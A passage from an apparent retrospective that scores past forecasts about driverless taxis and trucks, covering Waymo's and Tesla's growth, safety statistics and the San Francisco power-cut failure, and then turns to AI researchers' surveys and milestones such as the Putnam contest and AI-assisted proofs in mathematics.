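| Zimmer (2016): private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Most households in nearly all of them owned a car | Wrong |
| Zimmer (2016): all Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2026 | At most a few per cent | Wrong |
| RethinkX (2017): 95% of passenger miles in driverless fleets | 2030 | Not due yet | Still open |

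Both of the "right but later" verdicts are generous. In January 2026 a Tesla Model S drove from Los Angeles to New York with no human intervention, according to Hurd's *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*. The car belonged to enthusiasts, not to Tesla, and it used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance program that requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. A few weeks earlier the Tesla owner David Moss had travelled from California to South Carolina, more than 2,700 miles in under three days, without intervening (Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026)). CleanTechnica (2026) thought Moss's trip "sort of" settled Musk's promise, because Tesla had not made the drive itself and Moss had not gone to New York. The January drive did reach New York. One successful trip fulfils a promise of a demonstration,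 but it is very little evidence of how often the software fails.

GM's launch came about three years late, when Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Cruise also had small services in Phoenix and Austin by the end of that year. It never reached what most people would call large scale, and it has since closed. A strict judge could call GM's promise wrong, though Ammann could reply that the condition he attached to it was not met.

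Fortune (2025) described Musk's million robotaxis as "a future that never came". Musk cannot blame regulators, because in 2017 Texas passed a law allowing driverless cars on its roads, and Tesla still carried no passengers there without a human supervisor until 2026.

Zimmer and Musk also disagreed about who would own the cars, and Zimmer has been right so far. Musk expected Tesla owners to rent out their cars. Zimmer argued that few people would want to rent their cars to strangers and that passengers would expect the cleanliness and reliability of a managed fleet. Every significant American robotaxi service today is a managed fleet.

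### From Phoenix to fourteen cities

Waymo opened its first commercial service near Phoenix in December 2018, with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a driverless version to the public, the first service of its kind. Anyone who predicted only that people could hail a driverless taxi somewhere in the United States by 2021 was therefore right, but the companies were wrong to promise large fleets by then.

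Several of these companies then gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own to Toyota in April 2021, five months before the date by which Zimmer had expected most Lyft rides to be driverless. Ford had moved its launch to 2022, but in October of that year it closed Argo AI, which was developing its self-driving system, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford decided that a profitable driverless business was still a long way off and that its money was better spent on driver assistance.

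Cruise lasted longer. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), it was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over with them trapped underneath, dragging them about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. GM halted the service nationwide, then stopped funding Cruise in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

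By then Waymo was growing quickly. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. On 1 September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). In October it announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across five cities it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

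The best figures on Waymo's use come from California, where companies have to report their rides to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Before it opened to the public in 2020, Waymo gave at most about 100 driverless rides a week in total. Its weekly rides have therefore grown several thousandfold in six years, or about fourfold a year on average.

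Growth has since slowed considerably. September's total was 50% higher than a year before, but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. Third-quarter rides fell 3% from the second quarter, to 4.08 million. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which probably explains part of the decline.

Waymo's cars meanwhile drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter, and 47.9% of those miles were without a passenger, up from 41.1%. Taxis always have to drive empty to their next customer, but the miles Waymo's cars drove with no ride assigned rose by 50%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas. The second explanation fits with California's decision in August to let Waymo expand to parts of 18 counties. If that explanation is right, the empty share should fall again as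 those areas open.

### Whether Tesla's service is driverless

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car to supervise. Brooks wrote on 1 January 2026 that the company had "put on a facade of being operational". He was right on that date by the strict definition of a robotaxi.

The first rides without a monitor followed within weeks, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove From L.A. to NYC With Zero Help* (2026). They were rare for months. Even in late August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. By early September, Tesla had removed monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026).

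In November Tesla was operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In Austin and Dallas its vehicles included the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Its Bay Area cars still had supervising drivers. Kothari attributes this to California's rules in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. California allows driverless taxis, and Waymo runs more than half its fleet there, but the state requires permits and a good deal of reporting.

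Tesla's critics are right that its robotaxi service is small, but those who say every car has a supervisor are out of date. In July Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor, as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The total passed a million by 3 September. That is roughly 100,000 miles a week between the two announcements, while Waymo's cars were driving about 2.5 million a week in California alone. Later in September only eight Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin over seven days, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*. Tesla has published no breakdown of its miles by city and no detailed safety data, so outsiders can't check how well the cars drive. Waymo had to report its collisions in California, counting any contact however minor,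 and it reported 201 in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles.

### Zoox and driverless trucks

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, uses a small vehicle with no steering wheel in which passengers sit facing each other. It began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to selected riders in San Francisco two months later. Brooks considered Zoox a very distant second to Waymo. Zoox and the Cybercab show that Ford's idea of a taxi without a steering wheel was sound, but no one in the United States opened such a service to the public until four years after Ford's date, and Ford was not involved.

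Trucks are further behind. The developer Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put an observer back in the driver's seat, though the observer was not supposed to drive. Kodiak, another developer, started with driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oil fields, where there is little other traffic. Neither service was large enough to affect truck drivers' employment.

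### How large the errors were

The delays below run from the end of the promised year to December 2026, or to the date when the promise came true.

| Promise | Delay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GM's launch in several cities | About 3 years | Closed |
| Musk's coast-to-coast drive | About 8 years | Done, with a person supervising |
| Musk's million robotaxis | 6 years so far | All companies' American robotaxis together are less than 1% of a million |
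| Waymo's million trips a day | 6 years so far | About 90,000 a day |
| Ford's car with no steering wheel | 5 years so far | Abandoned |
| Most Lyft rides driverless | 5 years so far | At most about 4% |
| End of private car ownership in big cities | 1 year so far | Hardly begun |

If a promise is still unfulfilled, the number of years it is overdue is a poor measure of how wrong it was. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership is only a year late, but it is further from coming true than Waymo's target, which is six years late. Comparing each delay with the time the forecaster allowed also helps. GM gave itself about two years and took five. Musk allowed 14 months for the coast-to-coast drive, and it took more than nine years, about eight times as long.

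Waymo's 90,000 trips a day is an estimate, because the company doesn't publish rides for every city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, uses figures collected by Bloomberg to list the size of the fleet in each place, which adds up to at least 3,800 cars. Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month is too high. Herger assumes that the Bay Area alone accounts for 1.4 million, which is close to the total of 1.53 million for all of California, including Los Angeles. California has about 57% of the cars. If cars elsewhere are equally busy, Waymo provided about 2.7 million rides in September (1.53 million ÷ 0.57), or 90,000 a day.

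Waymo now provides 9% of the million trips a day it had in mind in 2018, with 19% of the cars. It had assumed each car would make 50 trips a day, but each now makes about 24. At that rate, it would need roughly 42,000 cars for a million trips a day. If rides keep growing by 50% a year, Waymo will reach a million a day in 2032. If they double every year, it will do so in early 2030. It would then have met its target about 9 to 12 years late.

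The same estimate gives an upper limit on the driverless share of Lyft's rides, which Zimmer had forecast. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, or 69 million a month. Even if every Waymo passenger in the country had booked through Lyft, only about 4% of Lyft's rides would have been driverless. The actual share was lower, because most Waymo passengers use Waymo's own app or Uber's.

Robotaxis are now a visible but small part of American ride-hailing. Uber counted about 1.4 billion trips in the United States in 2019. With Lyft's trips and growth since then, the total is probably between 2 and 3 billion a year. Waymo provides about 32 million a year at September's rate, or between 1% and 2% of the total. Its share is much higher in San Francisco, where it has more than 1,200 cars, and zero in most of the country.

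Self-driving cars account for a tiny share of all driving in the United States. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 825 billion a quarter. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, so it probably drove about 59 million nationwide, or one in every 14,000 miles driven. Only about 31 million of those 59 million miles were with a passenger on board. Tesla and Zoox drove too few miles to change the result.

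RethinkX expected driverless cars to account for 95% of passenger miles by 2030. Driverless cars carrying passengers now account for about 0.004% of vehicle miles. Passenger miles and vehicle miles are not strictly comparable, but no adjustment for the difference could close a gap of about 25,000 times. To reach 95% by the end of 2030, driverless travel would have to grow more than tenfold every year. If it doubled every year, it would reach 95% in about 2041. The deadline has not passed, but the forecast is almost certain to be wrong. People remembered the year 2030, but the forecast gave ten years from regulatory approval, which RethinkX assumed would come in about 2021. RethinkX could argue for a later deadline because approval has come state by state and is still incomplete.

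## Why self-driving cars took longer than promised

When carmakers and technology firms made their promises, their cars could already complete ordinary trips. But a taxi service needs cars that complete millions of trips without a serious mistake, and the companies needed evidence that theirs could. Developing such cars and gathering the evidence both took years longer than the companies had allowed.

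### From a good demonstration to a reliable service

A demonstration can make a self-driving car seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It has about a 97% chance of completing a 30-mile demonstration without one, and its passengers will probably be impressed. But 1,000 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would make about 100 serious mistakes a day.

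Human drivers are much more reliable than a car that fails every 1,000 miles. In 2013, Americans had about one reported crash every 530,000 miles and one death every 92 million. Not every mistake causes a crash, but the car would still have to improve several hundredfold to be comparable.

Progress also gets harder because there are many more rare problems than common ones. The next table, another invented illustration, assumes that the car fails in each situation listed until engineers deal with it.

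| Kinds of difficult situation | How often each kind occurs | Failures from the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once every 10,000 miles | One every 1,000 miles |
| 100 | Once every 1 million miles | One every 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 | Once every 100 million miles | One every 100,000 miles |

Fixing the first ten problems cuts failures roughly tenfold. The next tenfold cut takes another 100 fixes, and the one after that takes another 1,000. Engineers also have to find the problems. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. In this example, that is enough driving to encounter a typical problem from the group of 100 once, but only about 13 of the group of 1,000.

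In practice, the problem is less discouraging than this, because one improvement can handle many rare situations at once and engineers can create more of them in simulation. More data also reduces errors, but slowly. If driving errors fell with data at the rate Baidu's researchers measured for image classification in 2017, cutting them tenfold would take about 1,700 times as much data.

A company could make excellent progress and still miss its promised date. If it cut its failure rate tenfold every two years, it would need six years to go from one failure every 1,000 miles to one every million.

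### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Even a company with a safe enough car would have had trouble proving it. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers did.

Let F be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a probability of about e^(−Fn) of driving n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than that, its operator needs a distance that such a fleet would survive only 5% of the time:

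e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any they knew of, would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Google had 55 cars and had driven less than 1/200 of that distance in six years.

A fleet with no deaths is also the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculated the first distance and the last two in the table below, and the distances for one and two deaths follow from the same method. The last column uses Waymo's recent pace. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, including about 50.7 million since March.

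| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | RAND's 100 cars | Waymo's pace in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| No worse than people, after one death | 435 million | 20 years | 2.1 years |
| No worse than people, after two deaths | 578 million | 26 years | 2.8 years |
| Its death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 43 years |
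| At least an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below people's | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 56 years |

Waymo has driven nearly the distance in the first row, but that row applies only if there have been no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been in some. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo and other cars waiting at a traffic light, killing one person. The calculation counts every death, whoever was at fault. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

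Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes less driving. A fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injured people no more often than human drivers did. A developer could therefore collect useful evidence by running a small public service, but it could not collect enough evidence about deaths before opening one. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes for this reason, and Waymo's gradual expansion from the Phoenix suburbs was in effect a pilot scheme.

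American regulators never required companies to drive 275 million miles to prove their cars were safe, so RAND's calculation did not legally restrict them. But a company that expanded before it had enough evidence of safety was taking a large risk. Cruise lost its California permits after one crash. RAND published the report in spring 2016, before Ford, Lyft's president and Elon Musk made their promises of that year, so they could have known that a large fleet within a few years would have to operate without good evidence about deaths.

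### Crash rates so far

Waymo's own researchers have published the main peer-reviewed comparisons. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

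Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Some types of crash have fallen much more than others:

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
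|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 |

Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the other driver probably causes most of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

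Teoh and his colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate.

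Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but this is not directly comparable with the IIHS figure of 35%. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

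The evidence covers a narrow range of driving. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of Waymo's five cities in the data gets much snow. Auto Service World notes that nearly half the Waymos in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate, so these results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types, which can be done without mileage, across all the companies that report to the government. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

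Waymo is probably much safer than the average human driver where it operates, so it may have been more cautious than it needed to be. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That is a good argument for society, but a single company has to consider that one shocking crash can put it out of business, even if its cars have prevented many others.

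### Maps, weather, rules and costs

Companies also made the problem easier by limiting where their cars could go. Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped in detail. The map gives the expected positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car's software can focus on whatever moves or has changed. But the company has to map each new city, test its cars there, and keep the maps up to date.

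Weather limits the service too. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars couldn't handle floods. The company's safety figures don't yet cover Denver, one of its newest cities, where winters are snowy.

Federal vehicle standards were an obstacle for some designs because they were written for cars with human drivers and required steering wheels, pedals and mirrors. RAND expected that revising them would take years, partly because nobody yet knew what the right changes were. This helps explain the wait for a car without a steering wheel, like the one Ford promised. It doesn't explain the delay to driverless taxis in general, because Waymo could use ordinary cars with the driver's seat empty, and states such as Arizona and Texas allowed this.

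Cost did more to limit the size of fleets than to prevent services from opening. Suppose that sensors and computers add $100,000 to the price of a car that works for five years. At 24 trips a day, roughly Waymo's present average, they add about $2.30 to each trip, which a busy service can afford. But a fleet of 42,000 cars, enough for the million daily trips Waymo once had in mind, would cost an extra $4.2 billion up front. The company must also pay for depots, charging, cleaning and the people who assist the cars.

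### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

A robotaxi has no driver, but the company that runs it employs people to help. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a question to an employee, who looks at the scene and answers. During this remote assistance, the software keeps doing the driving. If the car still can't move, someone has to go and fetch it.

A small team can look after a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. This arrangement failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Requests came in faster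 than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

A backlog like this grows quickly. If a team can answer 100 requests a minute but receives 150, after an hour 3,000 cars will be waiting, and the newest request will take half an hour to reach a person. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, Stanford CIS observed, so helping each car separately might not clear the road.

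Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over. At a later hearing, officials heard that Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The backlog had also delayed answers on the phone line that emergency crews use to reach the company. Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that the city relied too much on emergency crews to move stranded cars.

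Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). That seems right, since the cars crossed thousands of dark traffic lights. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not adapted them to a larger one. It has since given its cars information about power cuts so they can cross with fewer requests. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

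Crash statistics do not include this kind of failure, because a car that stops in front of a fire engine has not hit anything. Waymo also could not have learned much about such failures from a few dozen cars in a suburb. Some problems appear only once a fleet is large, which is another reason growth was slower than companies expected.

### Why the company with the most data came later

Tesla began carrying passengers without a human monitor more than five years after Waymo did, even though it had far more driving data. Its admirers had expected the recordings from its customers' cars to let it develop self-driving cars first. In mid-2016, Tesla's customers drove more miles in half a day than Google's test cars had driven in six years. By the end of 2025, Tesla owners had driven several billion miles with the company's supervised driving software.

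The claim was therefore wrong about who would be first. Cruise, Baidu and Zoox also opened driverless services before Tesla, despite having far less data.

Self-driving cars took longer than promised partly because supervised miles help train the software but are weak evidence that it is safe. If an owner grabs the wheel, nobody can be certain what the car would have done next. Engineers can simulate the rest of the journey, but only driverless miles provide a direct measure of how often the car crashes with nobody to correct it. Most driving is also uneventful, so another million miles may teach the software very little.

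Sensors probably mattered as well. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. A car with several types of sensor is less likely to miss an obstacle, because lidar may still detect one that glare or darkness hides from a camera. Musk has long argued that people drive with their eyes alone, that lidar is an expensive crutch, and that software has trouble when its sensors disagree. Waymo also had the advantage of detailed maps, while Tesla was attempting the harder task of making a car that could drive almost anywhere.

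Waymo also had a stronger financial reason than Tesla to remove the driver. It could not build a profitable taxi business while it paid someone to sit in every car, whereas Tesla could sell driver-assistance software for years and leave customers responsible for the driving. Tesla had also told buyers in 2016 that their cars already had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, so adding lidar later would have meant awkwardly admitting that the claim was wrong.

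Waymo differs from Tesla in all of these ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed. The success of Waymo, Cruise, Baidu and Zoox shows that a company could launch a driverless service without millions of customers' cars, but all four used both lidar and detailed maps, so we can't tell which was more important.

Tesla argues that its approach will grow faster because it builds its own cars in large numbers, equips them with cheap cameras and aims to do without detailed maps of each city. Some evidence now supports this. In one week in October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and Musk declared victory. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles nationally. In the summer, Tesla's cars had driven about 100,000 miles a week without a monitor, while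 Waymo's had averaged nearly 4 million a week in the spring. If these figures are comparable, Waymo's lead fell from about fortyfold to sevenfold within months.

In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total might include supervised driving and tests from before the service opened. So far Tesla has also expanded one limited area at a time, much as Waymo did, though it may be able to do so more cheaply. It is not yet clear whether Tesla's data and low costs will eventually give it the largest driverless fleet.

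## How researchers' surveys and sceptics' forecasts of the same years did

Carmakers, investors and consultants made most of the popular forecasts, and many of them had something to sell. AI researchers and a few well-known sceptics made more careful predictions in the same years, but the researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, and the sceptics did not foresee what language models would be able to do.

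### The survey of 2016

The best-known survey of the period is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016 the team invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before to take part. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, because people with strong views on it might have been more likely to answer.

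The team put each of 32 milestones to a random group of 24 to 52 respondents. Some gave the years by which the chance of reaching the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance of reaching it within three set periods. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and published the year in which the average reached 50%. So "translation by 2024" means the group, on average, gave machines a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by 2024.

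These dates depend on the method used to analyse the survey answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed the same answers with a method that gives less influence to extreme views. The date for beating people at all Atari video games moved from about 2025 to late 2033, and the date for writing a bestseller from 2049 to 2059.

The wording of the question also affected forecasts. People asked to name the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability expected it sooner than people asked how likely it was within a given period. In a similar survey in 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported a 57% difference, but their coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale implies that timelines were 43% shorter among people asked to name years (1 − e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.43).

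Question wording had the largest effect when Grace and colleagues asked about tasks and occupations separately. They asked most respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and those respondents gave an even chance of this within 45 years. They asked the rest the same question about every occupation, and the answer was 122 years. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. Respondents apparently had no stable view about events so far off.

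### How the milestones turned out

Survey respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. The table gives scores for twelve of the milestones and jobs.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 but never proved itself against the very best | Probably right |
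| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Nobody has shown a robot that matches a shop worker | Wrong |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | GPT-4 did so for most popular languages in 2023 | Right |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | Right but sooner than said |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020 | Right but sooner than said |
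| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | GPT-4 did so in 2023 | Right but sooner than said |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | A few driverless trucks operate in Texas | Still open |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | No machine does the whole job | Still open |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No clear case yet | Still open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Models did so in late 2025 | Right but sooner than said |
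| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Robots have done parts of operations on animal tissue | Still open |
| Devise and prove publishable theorems routinely and without help | 2059 | Models prove major theorems, but people usually choose the questions | Still open |

StarCraft shows why the definition of "feasible" matters. DeepMind could probably have beaten the best players with another year of work, but it moved on to other projects, so this can't be confirmed.

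If even-chance dates are good forecasts, about half the milestones should arrive early and half late. The dates up to 2026 look reasonable by that standard, since some milestones came early, one came about on time and one clearly missed its date. In January 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, the researchers seemed a little too optimistic. According to Zhang and colleagues, the researchers' 2016 answers implied that about four of the milestones would have been met by then, but only two had been, Atari and poker.

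The researchers did much worse at judging which tasks were hard. They expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a program could match the best students in the Putnam contest, but the Putnam result came first. The milestone they expected soonest, beating the best human players at the simple video game Angry Birds, was still unmet in January 2022. They had assumed that what is difficult for people is also difficult for machines, contrary to Moravec's paradox.

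### Mathematics as a test

The survey's date for the Putnam, an annual contest for North American undergraduates in which many entrants score close to zero, was about 24 years too late. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. A month later a program from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems on the 2025 paper, though not all within the time limit.

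Much larger results followed in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that in May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, in September OpenAI produced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of further solutions.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in the field. The proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and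 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library have verified the proof.

Even people who followed the field closely did not expect an apparent AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still had the date at 2035 a week earlier. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that somebody at dinner the night before asked whether AI would need several more years.

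On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many directions) maps some smaller closed part of that space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

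These results still don't quite meet the survey's milestone for theorems, which requires a machine to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that a top journal would publish, and to come up with those theorems itself.

The results are now routine, but it is harder to establish whether the models worked autonomously. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the model for months. The invariant subspace result seems to have needed much less human help.

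Publication is also a problem for the Riemann proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. Their argument is about what mathematics is for and doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. It is also weaker against the five-page invariant subspace paper.

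The condition that clearly remains unmet is that machines also generate the theorems, since people posed all these famous problems long before, so the milestone as worded is still open. But the date of 2059 now looks far too late, unless machines take decades longer to learn to choose worthwhile questions than to answer some of the hardest ones.

### How later surveys moved

In autumn 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same kind of researchers again. Of the 2,652 people they wrote to, 296 gave usable forecasts. The forecast dates for 13 of the first survey's 18 milestones had moved earlier. The Putnam date had come forward by 29 years, publishable theorems by 12 and the bestseller by 25, to 2034. These are large changes, especially because the 2019 survey required a laboratory to reach the milestone and announce it, whereas in 2016 a laboratory only had to be capable of reaching it.

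Better information about particular tasks barely changed the overall forecast. By Zhang and colleagues' method, researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2058, and those surveyed in 2019 gave it the same odds by 2060. Forty-nine people answered both surveys, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could be random.

Researchers also had trouble predicting events that were only months away. In a 2019 survey, they gave an even chance that a program would beat people at all Atari games by 2024. DeepMind announced that it had done so five or six months after the survey.

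The next survey, in 2022, again put human-level AI at about 2060. In autumn 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the date came forward to 2047. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, so the answers to two nearly equivalent questions still differed by about 70 years. The forecast for human-level AI had hardly changed in the six years in which researchers developed the transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it moved by 13 years in the first survey after ChatGPT became famous. Most respondents evidently revised their views after the breakthrough, when the public did, so the surveys gave little advance warning of it.

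### Brooks on self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, had worked on AI for 42 years when he published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) on 1 January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he wrote that he had made them to counter the hype of the time, such as the belief that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear. He promised to review his predictions every year until 2050.

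Brooks used three kinds of forecast. "By" a year means the event will have happened by then. "NET" ("no earlier than") means it will not happen before the given year. "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050.

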